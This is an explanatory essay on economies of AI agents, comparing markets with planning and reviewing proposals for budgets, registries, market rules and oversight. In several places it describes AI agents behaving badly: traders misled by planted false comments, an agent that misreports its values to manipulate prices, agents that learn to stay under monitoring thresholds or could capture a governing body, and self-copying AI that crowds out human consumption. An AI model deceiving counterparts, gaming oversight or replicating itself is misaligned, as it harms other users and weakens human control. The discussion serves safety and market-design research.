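A crash like the one in 2010 might be less likely in a market for computing time. Potential buyers in 2010 couldn't tell whether the price was falling for a good reason. An agent that needs a GPU-hour for its own job knows roughly what the hour is worth to it, so a sudden fall in the price gives it a reason to buy. An agent that buys hours mainly to resell them would have to guess what others will pay, as traders in shares do.

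### High-frequency negotiation

AI agents may also speed up bargaining. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, predicts "high-frequency negotiation", in which people's assistants haggle with one another ever faster to get the best deals. For example, if two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation, one might give way in return for a payment, which it can spend on another request that matters more to its user.

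This could produce better outcomes than first come, first served, because the accommodation would go to the user who cares more about it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest thinking of the extra computing as an investment in finding agreement. They also expect users with more capable agents to get better deals. They cite the flash crash as a warning about what fast automated trading can do when it is closely tied to the human economy.

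Bargaining may also cost more than the deal is worth. Suppose a security check is worth 3 cents to the buyer and costs the seller 1 cent, so a trade at any price between the two creates a gain of 2 cents. If each side spends 0.1 cents on tokens in every round of haggling, ten rounds use up the whole gain. Each agent may still have a reason to continue, since another round could win it more than 0.1 cents from the other. A posted price or a single round of sealed bids avoids this waste, although neither lets agents discuss unusual needs.

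High-frequency negotiation between AI agents is still a prediction. The purchasing agents in *Magentic Marketplace* had nearly the opposite problem, because they often accepted the first offer they received.

### When similar models make the same mistake

Developers build most agents on a small number of models, so agents with different owners may respond to the same news in the same way. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents doesn't solve this. They separate each agent's trading into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over N agents is

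(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as the population grows, so the second sets a floor on the variance. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and found a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of about 0.010. With 100 independent agents, the variance would be only 0.0002.

Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. Buying models from several companies may therefore provide less diversity than it seems to. But the result is based on 21 pairs from only seven models, some of them quite weak.

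Similar behaviour among agents helped when their information was good. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. As language-model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. With these comments, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value when all the traders were language models as when all of them traded at random.

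The agents had some reason to believe the comments, since the comments all agreed, their argument was plausible, and nothing contradicted them. Each market contained only one family of models, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture would have resisted the comments. It does suggest that separate sources of information matter at least as much as separate models.

Crowding can hurt agents even without false news. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had eleven agents repeatedly choose between two sides. Agents on the less crowded side won a point and the others lost one, much like choosing the emptier of two computing clusters. One agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored ten running on the weaker Flash-Lite by 0.11 points a round. When six agents ran on the stronger model, they scored 0.33 points a round less than the other five. When all eleven ran on it, they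 lost an average of 0.40 points each per round, compared with about 0.25 if they had chosen by coin flip.

These results come from one to three runs per setting, so the single strong agent's advantage could be chance. The game also had no prices. In a market, the crowded cluster would become more expensive, which would give some agents a reason to leave.

Chong and colleagues tried to keep agents from crowding into the same choice by giving each one a private random number that it could use to choose. This made the stronger agents' choices less similar in two of three group sizes, but the agents were no more successful. Most agents mentioned the number without acting on it.

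Other experiments look more reassuring. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, reports that Federal Reserve researchers found such agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a classic experiment in which people tend to produce price bubbles. The models didn't reliably produce large bubbles, but their strategies also varied less than people's. These findings are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues, because agents that ignore one another can still make the same mistake when they read the same false report.

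The most encouraging evidence comes from agents trading real money. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes a system in which every agent ran on the same Qwen3 model but followed its own user's instructions. The agents sometimes rushed towards the same tokens, but 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying the token and others were selling it. A period with many buyers and only one seller would count, so the figure doesn't rule out strong herding, but it does show that copies of one model can take opposite sides when their instructions differ.

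Agents on a computing cluster would have some of this variety already, because they work on different jobs with different deadlines. They would be most alike when news affects all of them, such as a rumour that a third of the chips will be offline tomorrow. The operator could make each agent wait a random time of up to ten seconds before it acts on such news. With 1,000 agents, about 100 would then act each second, and later ones would see how the earlier ones had changed the price. This would delay agents by an average of five seconds and wouldn't correct a false rumour, but an agent that checked the maintenance logs would have time to trade against the rumour.

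## Problems that prices coordinate badly

A market can produce a poor result even when prices have settled and every agent is honest. This tends to happen when goods are worth more together than apart, when separate pieces of work have to fit together, when there is no time to find out who should act, or when a trade affects agents outside it. Economists have mostly studied these problems in companies and governments, and defenders of markets have a reply to each.

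### Goods that are worth more together

Goods are complements when they are worth more together than apart, so the value of one depends on getting the other. Suppose an operator has one GPU-hour and one block of memory to sell. Agent A needs both, so it values the pair at 10 credits and either one alone at nothing. Agent B has a smaller job that can use either one, and it would pay 7 credits for one and nothing more for the second. The best allocation gives both to A.

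Pricing the two goods separately cannot produce this allocation. To keep B from buying, each good must cost at least 7 credits, so the pair would cost at least 14, more than A will pay. Auctioning the goods one after the other is risky for A. If it outbids B for the GPU-hour at 7 credits, it has to outbid B again for the memory, and ends up paying 14 credits for a pair worth 10.

The operator can solve this by pricing the pair separately, for example at 9 credits for both and 7.5 for either one alone. Two goods then need three prices, but ten goods have 1,023 possible bundles, and 30 have more than a billion. Nisan and Segal proved that if agents may value bundles in any way, a procedure that always finds the best allocation has to reveal a price for every bundle. It therefore needs at least as much communication as sending one agent's complete list of values.

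Even an operator that accepts a worse allocation may need a great deal of communication. With two agents, it can guarantee at least half the maximum value by selling everything as a single lot to the higher bidder. But Nisan and Segal showed that guaranteeing any more than half can take about 138 billion bits for 40 goods. A one-gigabit connection would carry that many bits in under two and a half minutes, but the number grows so fast that 60 goods would take almost four years. The agents would also need time to work out their values. An agent that could judge 100 bundles a second would need about four months to judge every bundle that can be made from 30 goods.

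Defenders of markets reply that these are worst cases, and that most agents want only a few bundles. In a combinatorial auction, agents bid on the bundles they want, and a program picks the most valuable set of bids that don't overlap. If 1,000 agents each name three bundles, the program has 3,000 bids to compare. According to Nisan and Segal, programs in the early 2000s could already find the best set for hundreds of goods and thousands of bids. They mention radio licences and online purchasing as applications. Stanford University's profile *Paul Milgrom* credits the economist with co-inventing one type, the combinatorial clock auction.

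Markets also work better when agents' needs are simpler. If all the goods are substitutes, one price per good is enough, and agents can find these prices with a manageable amount of communication. Nisan and Segal call this condition very restrictive. A weaker condition is that a good never adds more value for an agent when the agent already has more goods. Finding the best allocation can still take an enormous amount of communication, but the operator can get at least half the maximum value by selling the goods one at a time, each to the agent that gains most from it.

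A developer can sometimes remove the problem by selling GPUs and memory together as standard machines. Agent A then makes one bid for one machine. Agents that need an unusual mixture pay for parts they don't use, but this may cost less than running an auction with thousands of package bids.

### Work that has to fit together

Suppose three agents have to move a company's payment system to a new database. Any minute between 2:00 and 3:00 will do, but all three must switch in the same minute, or payments will fail.

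If the operator sold the right to switch in each minute, every minute should have the same price because all are equally good. Equal prices wouldn't help the agents choose the same minute. Three agents choosing at random from 60 minutes would all pick the same one only once in 3,600 attempts on average. A lead agent could solve the problem with one message telling everyone to switch at 2:00.

In their 1992 textbook on organisations, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called such features of a plan "design attributes". People know in advance how the parts should relate, and getting this relationship wrong does far more harm than choosing a slightly worse plan that everyone follows. Switching all three agents at 2:00 might do little harm even if 2:10 would have been better, but if two switch at 2:00 and the third at 2:10, payments fail for ten minutes. An organisation therefore benefits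 from announcing a plan, even an imperfect one. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) quotes the textbook's view that management's key role is "to ensure coordination".

Reiter (1999), in *Coordination of Economic Activity*, found the same difficulty in a model of just-in-time production, where parts must arrive exactly when the next producer needs them. Clearing prices existed, but the market could not coordinate the producers efficiently, even though they all followed its rules without regard to their own interests. Direct messages between producers worked. When Reiter changed the demand for the final products, both methods worked, but the market required more information. He compares the problem to two musicians playing a duet. A rule that lets each start at any time within the same two seconds isn't good enough, because they might not start together.

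Agents can use direct messages to make agreements as well as to give orders. In one of Reiter's examples, a tractor maker and an outside supplier agree on when the supplier will deliver transmissions. Two agents could agree on a data format in the same way, but a format that hundreds of agents have to use probably needs a single announcement.

Developers can also divide work so that fewer parts made by different teams have to fit together. *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 2005) compares two ways of dividing work. A company can put everyone who makes engines in one department and everyone who makes truck bodies in another, or it can give each truck model a division that makes both. In the paper's model, a division manager sees both parts and can make them match. With separate departments, a top manager has to match them using reports,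 which may be wrong. If each of two reports is independently right 90% of the time, both are right only 81% of the time.

For AI agents, this suggests giving one agent or a small team the whole payment page, including the server code behind it, and letting such teams bid against one another for complete features. The market would then trade pieces of work that have few connections to each other. Dividing the work this way also lets one team try a new method before the others adopt it. But several teams may write similar code that a specialised department would have written once.

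*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) offers the best defence of decentralisation. In its model, self-interested division managers know their own local conditions and can distort what they tell others. As the need for coordination grows, the managers communicate better with one another but worse with headquarters. Letting them decide can therefore be better than having headquarters decide, even when coordination is extremely important. However, this supports discussion between divisions, not prices. The argument also matters less when one developer owns all the agents and can trust their reports.

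### When there is no time to find out who should act

A market can be slow because agents duplicate one another's work or wait for someone else to go first. Bolton and Farrell (1990) modeled this in *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay* with companies deciding whether to enter an industry that has room for only one. Each company knows its own cost of entry but not its rival's. In every period it either enters, which it can't undo, or waits.

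The same model can describe two agents that could each repair a failed server. The repair is worth 10 credits to the group. The work costs each agent either 1 or 5 credits with equal probability, and only that agent knows which. An agent that does the repair alone earns 8 credits. If both do it, the buyer needs only one result, so competition drives the payment to zero and both lose what they spent.

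A cheap agent starts at once. It has a 50% chance of being the only one to start, so it expects to earn 4 credits for work that costs it 1. An expensive agent would also expect to earn 4 credits, but its work costs 5, so it waits to see whether the other agent starts. If neither starts, each knows that the other is expensive too. Each then starts with a probability of 3/8 per round, which makes starting and waiting equally attractive.

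The table shows the value of the repair minus the cost of the work. In the urgent case, the repair is worthless unless an agent starts in the first round. The last column is for a central scheduler that has no information about costs and assigns the work to a random agent.

| Costs | Probability | Agents decide, urgent | Agents decide, no hurry | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap | 25% | 8 | 8 | 9 |
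| One cheap, one expensive | 50% | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Both expensive | 25% | 0 | 3.8 | 5 |
| Average | | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7 |

When the repair is not urgent, it is better to let the agents decide who does it, because the work usually goes to the one with the lower cost. When it is urgent, a scheduler that doesn't know their costs does better, because it always assigns exactly one agent. The scheduler's advantage in urgent cases grows when private information matters less. For example, if the lower cost is 2 credits instead of 1, assigning the repair at random is worth 6.5 credits, while leaving it to the agents is worth 5.5. Bolton and Farrell concluded that decentralisation is desirable when there is little urgency or much private information, but not when the problem is urgent and private information matters less.

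This result suggests that markets aren't always the fast option, although the agents in the model don't hold an auction. If both sent a sealed bid, the cheaper one would win and the other wouldn't duplicate its work. Before subtracting the cost of the delay, the average value would be 8 credits, 1 more than the random order produces. If the failed server costs the group half a credit a second, the auction has to finish within two seconds to be worth holding, and a language-model agent may need that long just to form its bid.

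The operator could hold the auction before anything breaks. Agents could bid each morning to be on call, and the winner would start work as soon as the server failed. The auction would still use the agents' private information, but nobody would have to bid during an emergency. This works for failures the operator can foresee, but less well for unforeseen ones.

Bolton and Farrell also found that the coordination problems disappear in very large populations if everyone knows how costs are distributed. Suppose a cluster is overloaded and about 100 of its 1,000 agents should move their jobs elsewhere. If the agents know that moving costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 credits, each agent with a cost below 1 can move without asking anyone, and usually between 80 and 120 will move.

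Having many agents doesn't help when a task needs exactly one. If each of 1,000 agents independently starts a repair with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that exactly one starts is about 37%. The chance that none starts is also about 37%, and in the remaining 26% of cases at least two agents do the same work.

### Costs and benefits that fall on other agents

An externality is a gain or loss that a trade causes for someone outside it and that the price leaves out. Suppose an agent buys a software package and can save 2 credits by installing it without a security check. Skipping the check adds a 0.1% chance of a break-in that would cost 10,000 credits, spread evenly over 1,000 agents. The expected damage is 10 credits, but the agent bears only 0.01 of a credit, so it skips the check. If all the agents do the same, they create a large shared risk that none of them has paid for.

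Public goods have the opposite problem, because the benefits go to others. Suppose a set of tests for shared code would save each of 1,000 agents about 0.05 credits and cost 10 credits to write. The tests are worth about 50 credits to the group, but an agent that writes them only for its own use loses about 9.95. The agent could sell access, but then agents that value the tests at less than the price would go without them, even though another copy costs almost nothing.

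The usual remedy is a corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. If the operator charges 9.99 credits for every unchecked installation, the agent faces the full expected damage, so it pays 2 credits for the check instead. A program can collect such a tax easily, and the operator can spend the money on public goods such as the tests. Fining the culprit after a break-in would not work as well, since few agents would have 10,000 credits. The other 999 agents could also bargain with the first and pay it to run the check, but organising that many contributions would probably cost more than the check.

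To set the tax, the operator has to estimate the damage and detect which installations were unchecked. It could instead ban unchecked installations or limit their number. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares setting a price with ordering a quantity. The two would have the same result if the regulator knew everything, but they differ when it is unsure about costs. A fixed price lets producers respond to their true costs, though the quantity may turn out wrong, while a fixed quantity is certain but may be far too expensive or leave cheap improvements unused.

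In Weitzman's model, the advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

where c is how steeply the cost of one more unit rises and b is how steeply the benefit of one more unit falls. The variance σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit. A price is better if c is larger than b, and a quantity is better if b is larger than c. Uncertainty about benefits doesn't appear in the formula because it hurts both methods equally, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

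Suppose the agents overload a shared database and the operator wants them to make fewer requests. The operator expects the best cut to be 4,000 requests a minute, at which point cutting another thousand would cost 6 credits and save 6. The cost of cutting another thousand rises by 1 credit for each thousand already cut (c = 1), but all these costs may turn out 2 credits higher or lower than expected (σ² = 4). The table gives the average loss compared with the best possible cut.

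| How the benefit changes | Charge of 6 credits per thousand requests | Fixed cut of 4,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (b = 0.5) | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Quickly (b = 2) | 2.67 | 0.67 |

With the charge, the agents cut either 2,000 or 6,000 requests, depending on their true costs. This uncertainty does little harm if each additional request slows the database by about the same amount. But if the database is close to crashing, a cut of 2,000 may be much too small, and a fixed limit is safer.

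Weitzman's extreme example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to provide them wastes money, because some airlines could fly more cheaply than others. But setting a price and waiting to see how many planes arrive could be disastrous. He thought setting quantities was also better for parts that a factory can't easily replace. If a factory runs short of specialised ball bearings, the machines and materials that depend on them stand idle, so the loss is far greater than the value of the bearings. Similarly, if an agent fails to deliver code that 50 other agents depend on, it could hold up the work of all 50.

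Having many agents strengthens the case for prices over fixed limits, provided the agents' costs differ. When some agents have higher costs than expected and others lower, the errors mostly cancel out in the total, and a charge makes the agents with the lowest costs cut the most. In the example with b = 2 and 1,000 agents, a charge would work better than assigning each agent a fixed cut if their costs were unrelated, but the fixed cuts would work better if the correlation between their costs exceeded about one half. Copies of one model doing similar jobs could well have costs that closely correlated, so they may need limits where a more varied population could use prices.

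An operator can also fix the total and let agents trade their shares of it, which Weitzman mentions as an even better method than individual quotas. The operator could issue permits for a safe number of requests a minute, and agents with urgent work would buy them from agents that can wait. Trading can do harm if the permits cover several things that each need protection. According to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, tradable limits are never the most efficient method when the regulated goods are complements or their benefits are independent. If agents could use the same permits for two databases, they might all crowd onto one.

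The choice between prices and fixed limits matters less if the operator can keep correcting its mistakes. Weitzman noted that his comparison of the two becomes irrelevant if planners can adjust continuously and producers respond at once. A cluster that changes its charges every few seconds comes much closer to this than a government that sets a pollution tax for several years. If the database slows down, the operator can raise the charge for using it. Fixed limits remain important for sudden or irreversible harm, such as a leak of customer data, which the operator can't undo by charging more afterwards.

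### Dividing a project between plans and markets

These arguments predict that a large population of AI agents will use both plans and markets, even within one project. Suppose 1,000 agents rebuild a company's payment system:

- A lead agent announces the data formats and the time of the switch, because everyone has to use the same ones.
- Agents bid for computing time and for separate repairs, where they differ in what they know and a slightly wrong price does little damage.
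- The operator limits the total load on the shared database and lets agents trade permits within that limit.
- Agents bid in advance to be on call, and the winner acts without an auction when something fails.

The boundary between plans and markets also depends on who owns the agents. Weitzman observed that companies almost never allocate their own resources by setting internal prices and letting departments maximise profit. Ford and General Motors tried this on a limited scale in the 1960s, then returned to planning. Coase's comparison of the costs of managing and trading can explain part of this, and Weitzman added that externalities inside companies may be another reason. A developer that owns all 1,000 agents might therefore plan more of the work than a group of independent owners would.

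Even where theory favours a market, its advantage may be small. Separate software repairs are among the tasks best suited to bidding, but when Fradkin and Krishnan compared a market with a central router on such repairs, neither was clearly better.

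## Proposals for designed economies of AI agents

The operator of a computing cluster can hand out credits, decide what agents may own and charge them for harm they cause. When the agents belong to thousands of people and companies, nobody has that authority, but a market still needs budgets, property rights and rules before trading can start. Since 2025, several groups have proposed ways to provide these. Most of the proposals have not been implemented, and the few experiments test only parts of them.

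### Planned and unplanned economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy is intentional if someone designed it for a purpose, but it can also emerge as more people use agents. It is permeable if events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa.

| | Mostly sealed | Permeable |
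|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A test market with play money | A city's market for delivery robots that also serves ordinary shops |
| Emergent | Agents trade mainly with one another because banks and shops can't easily deal with them | Agents buy, sell and invest in the ordinary economy |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent, permeable economy unless people act to prevent it. AI agents would join the existing economy, so a crash among them could do widespread financial harm to people. A completely sealed economy would avoid that risk but would be useless, because nothing the agents produced could reach anyone. Designers therefore have to choose which channels to open between the agents' economy and the human one.

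An unplanned economy might also stop serving people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. If nobody can reliably tell normal machines from ones that copy themselves faster, the faster copiers take over and human consumption falls to zero. In this extreme model, prices alone don't keep production directed at what people want.

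### A separate currency

Agents could have their own currency, which they could exchange for ordinary money only within limits. Suppose they hold a million credits and the operator converts at most 1% of them a day. If agents panic and try to cash out, only 10,000 credits can leave through the official exchange each day, which gives people time to find out what went wrong.

This limit would be hard to maintain if credits bought anything useful. An agent could spend 100 credits on GPU time and use it to run an outsider's job for dollars, bypassing the official exchange. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe a broader "leakage problem". An agent market is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but every channel for doing so can also let harm out. They want people to check consequential outputs, but concede that agents could produce far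 more than people can check.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest separate currencies for particular communities or goals, so that a failure in one would be less likely to spread. People already use community currencies, and early studies found that these can strengthen social ties but face obstacles to adoption. Hoarding is a common worry, and it may apply to agents too, since those in the simulated Nepalese town spent almost none of their cash gifts. Agents would also have to compare prices across currencies. With ten currencies, they would need to track 45 exchange rates unless everyone quoted prices in a common unit.

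### Equal budgets and the envy test

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same amount of agent currency. They draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island's resources in an auction, each with the same number of clamshells to spend. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover clamshells than their own. For AI agents, the auction would cover shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue.

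An example from *Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market* (Adsul, Babu and colleagues, 2010) shows how prices can allocate resources among agents. Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 credits each, and an operator is selling a day on a GPU cluster and a day on a laboratory robot, both of which can be divided. Ann values the full GPU day at 10 and the robot day at 3, while Ben values them at 3 and 10. Their agents report these values, and the operator finds prices at which both budgets are spent and everything sells. Those prices are 10 credits for each machine's day, so Ann gets the cluster and Ben gets the robot. Neither envies the other, because each values the other's purchase at only 3.

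Now suppose Ann switches to a more skilled agent. It works out what Ben wants and falsely reports that the robot is worth three times as much to Ann as the cluster. The robot's price rises to 15 credits and the cluster's falls to 5. The robot is still the better buy for Ben, so he spends his 10 credits on two thirds of the robot day. Ann's agent buys the whole cluster day for 5 credits and the rest of the robot day for another 5.

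| | GPU price | Robot price | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents honest | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ann's agent misreports | 5 | 15 | 11 | 6.67 |

Ann gains 10% and Ben loses a third, but the auction still passes the envy test. Ann's purchases would be worth 6.33 to Ben, slightly less than his own. Ben had the same budget and faced the same prices, so an agent that spent his credits well would have bought what Ann bought if he had preferred it. The test can't detect whether someone has manipulated the prices.

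Polak (2016), in *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies*, reports that such misreporting can at most double an agent's benefit in markets with fixed budgets. This holds when the values of different goods add up, as in the example, and also when the agent needs goods in fixed proportions. If agents instead earn their budgets by selling resources they own, the possible gain has no general limit, although Polak's most extreme examples involve an agent that owns nearly all of one good. This is a reason to set budgets independently of who owns the chips. *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* (2015) proves that, under certain conditions, the efficiency lost to strategic bidding approaches zero as fixed-budget markets grow.

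### When agents haggle instead

An agent's skill matters more when agents negotiate prices one at a time. If Ann and Ben each have 100 credits for GPU time, and Ann's agent negotiates 4 credits an hour while Ben's negotiates 5, Ann gets 25 hours and Ben gets 20. Ben would rather have Ann's hours, so the allocation fails the envy test even though their budgets are equal.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest thing to a trial of equal budgets. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the agents of 69 employees $100 each to trade the employees' belongings. The agents posted offers and haggled without asking the employees for approval. In the version whose trades the employees carried out, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

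Anthropic also ran simulated versions in which each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it for $38. Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so users couldn't make up for a weaker model that way.

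People hardly noticed the disadvantage. They gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. An operator therefore can't rely on complaints to find out whether some users' agents are getting worse deals. However, the experiment differed from a Dworkin auction in that people brought their own possessions and each pair of agents negotiated a separate price.

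Other experiments also found that stronger models bargain better. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger Qwen models got better deals as both buyers and sellers, and the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) closed 98.9% of their deals but took about three rounds on average, while perfectly rational agents would have needed 1.25. After accounting for losses from delay, they achieved 66% of the possible gains, compared with 96% for the rational agents.

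An operator that wants equal budgets to give equal buying power should therefore sell shared resources at the same price to everyone. Even then, a more capable agent may get more work out of the same GPU-hour, a difference the envy test misses because it compares only what people receive. The proposal also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that these people would need some other arrangement.

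### Who gets a budget

A system that gives every agent an equal budget is easy to exploit. Suppose ten users each have one agent with 100 credits, and one user registers nine more copies of their agent. That user now controls ten of the 19 budgets, or 53% of the credits.

A market's rules, not the technology, determine whether a copy of an AI agent gets its own budget. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated a market with 16 planning agents, 16 exact copies and eight customers. Under one set of rules, each copy was a new supplier with its own account. Under another, the original agent's owner licensed the copied skill, and temporary programs without accounts did the work. The same 64 tasks finished at the same times in both cases, but the first set of rules produced 40 economic participants and the second produced 24. The simulation doesn't show which rules work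 better, because every task succeeded and nobody tried to exploit the rules.

Tomašev and colleagues would tie some budgets to people instead of agents. To claim one, an agent's owner would need a credential proving that they are a unique human, perhaps from an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for one another. This would stop owners from getting more budgets by copying their agents, but it doesn't determine how much an agent working for a hospital with 10,000 patients should get.

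Agents could also carry credentials about their work. A marketplace might sign a statement that an agent had completed 500 security checks, and a new buyer could verify the signature without contacting earlier customers. The buyer would still have to trust the marketplace. Cryptography could also let an agent prove that it can afford a purchase without revealing its whole budget, which would make it harder for a seller to charge the most the agent could pay.

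More detailed records aren't always better, and someone has to decide how long a market should keep them. Hadfield and Koh point out that long histories can lead buyers to concentrate on a few agents with good records, and that erasing old information sometimes improves results. They also ask whether an agent that broke one contract by accident should be banned permanently.

### Rules for a safer market

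*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes market rules as one of four layers of protection, alongside safety standards for individual agents, monitoring, and outside regulation. It addresses the risk that many agents together might become dangerously capable even if none of them is on its own. Agents would reach outside data only through approved gateways, and each would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. An agent doing high-risk work would put down a deposit and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malicious or negligent behaviour. Market rules could also halt trading, or restrict a group that was rapidly accumulating computing power.

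Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea of a corrective tax to a shared database. Largely repetitive text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so an agent would pay a fee that rises with its text's similarity to existing entries. Adding a new and verifiable entry would cost little. The fee would discourage spam, but it could also penalize an agent that independently confirmed an important result, because the confirmation would look like a duplicate. They acknowledge that repetition is sometimes useful and that the fee would need a different measure of value for each kind of problem.

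Safety can be a competitive disadvantage. If thorough checks add 20% to an agent's costs and buyers can't see the difference, careless agents can undercut it. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that buyers would pay extra for. This works when an unsafe agent would harm the buyer, but much less well when it would harm others.

By the paper's own account, many of these measures are not yet fully developed in practice. They also need a central body to run the registry, collect taxes and order halts. Powerful companies or the agents themselves could capture that body.

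### Splitting the power to make rules

One response to the danger of capture is to divide authority. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a working paper from March, Ruan (2026) objects that in current systems the same agent often plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. Ruan proposes assigning these jobs to separate branches modelled on a government. A legislative branch would set the terms of a task, an executive branch would carry it out, and a judicial branch would check the work before its release. Agents would put down deposits in a digital token called NETX and could lose them for misconduct, and a progressive tax would limit monopolies.

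The only support for the proposal is a worked-out scenario in which agents settle financial transactions between countries. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation and so has an interest in the system's adoption. The design includes more than sixty specialised governance institutions, and the paper doesn't show that their protection would be worth the coordination overhead.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up from April, explains more clearly who would decide what. In its proposed system, people set the basic rules, such as the minimum deposit and how many agents must take part in a vote. Within those rules, agents debate and vote on budgets, deadlines and quality standards for their tasks. Software then turns the results into smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed terms automatically. Every agent has a human owner who answers for its conduct.

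This is explicitly a collective decision, and it could take a lot of work, because every agent has to read a proposal before voting on it. Ruan and Zhang cite some evidence that it may be worth the effort. In experiments by the political economist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, people sharing a common resource achieved 37% of the possible benefit when they couldn't communicate, and 97% to 100% when they could hold repeated discussions and had chosen their own penalties. People also complied better with rules they had made than with identical rules imposed on them.

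AI agents may respond differently. Ruan and Zhang describe a small replication with language models in which agents did as well as possible when they had agreements backed by penalties, but failed when they could only talk. Ruan and Zhang designed an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents to test their own system, but it was still in progress when they posted the paper.

The two safety proposals also disagree about secrecy. Ruan and Zhang want the rules on a public blockchain so that anyone can inspect them. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends hiding the exact conditions that trigger an intervention, because agents would otherwise learn to stay just below the threshold. A market could publish its rules and keep its monitoring thresholds secret, as tax authorities do with their criteria for audits, but owners would then have to trust whoever sets the thresholds.

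### Who could enforce a boundary

A company can seal off a market on its own cluster. Across the internet, how freely agents can trade across a market's boundary depends on many people's choices and, as Tomašev and colleagues write, "is not under the control of any single actor". Suppose each of 100 companies gains 5 credits by letting its agents trade outside the boundary, but each company that does so adds a risk that costs every company 0.1 credits. Opening up leaves a company 4.9 credits better off, whatever the others do. But if all 100 open up, each gains 5 credits and loses 10, which leaves it 5 credits worse off than if none had.

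The companies could escape this trap through an agreement or a law, and either would require a collective decision and a way to identify violators. Hadfield and Koh note that companies in the United States generally have to register with a state before they can sue in its courts, and that nothing similar exists for AI agents. They consider two ways to assign responsibility:

- **A registered owner answers for everything the agent does.** This is simple, but the law rarely holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent.
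- **The agent becomes a legal person that others can sue.** It would then need assets of its own that a court could seize.

Registration of agents could be encouraged rather than required. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Kevin Werbach's proposal for a basic level that gives an agent an identifier and a higher level that also records its function, its deployer and its access to data. Those who register at the higher level would get legal protections. Tomašev and colleagues mention the stricter option of making transactions with unregistered agents illegal.

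Payment companies could do some of the enforcing. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (*How to Count AIs*, 2026) propose a public registry that ties agents to known humans, and point out that card networks already check merchants' identities and risks. They think existing state business registries could be extended to agents fairly easily, but that global trade would eventually require international coordination. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can also avoid the card networks. Governments could probably police the points where agents deal with banks, cloud providers and large companies, which would make the boundary less permeable but would not close it.

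Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with supervised pilots, such as managing a university campus's energy or a city's delivery vehicles. A single operator can enforce the boundary in these settings, so a successful pilot would be little evidence that anyone could enforce one across the internet.

### Mission economies

Tomašev and colleagues also want to use agent markets for public goals such as slowing climate change. They borrow the economist Mariana Mazzucato's idea of a "mission economy", in which a society chooses a goal and shapes markets to reward progress towards it.

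Suppose a university wants to use less electricity in the evening, when power is scarce. It offers agents 2 credits for each kilowatt-hour they move to the night, with a budget of 1,000 credits a day. An agent that charges cars accepts because the cars can easily wait. An agent running a laboratory freezer refuses because the samples would spoil. The budget is enough to move up to 500 kilowatt-hours a day, and nobody has to hold a meeting to decide which machines to switch off.

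But someone first has to decide that evening electricity matters more than, say, cheaper student meals, and that it deserves 1,000 credits a day. The reward also involves hidden choices. If it doesn't account for comfort, agents may turn off the heating in student rooms. The university could charge them for every cold room, but then it would have to decide what a warm room is worth. A mission economy therefore brings back the collective decision, in the choice of goal, budget and rewards. Tomašev and colleagues accept this, since they say the mission should come from consensus and democratic processes.

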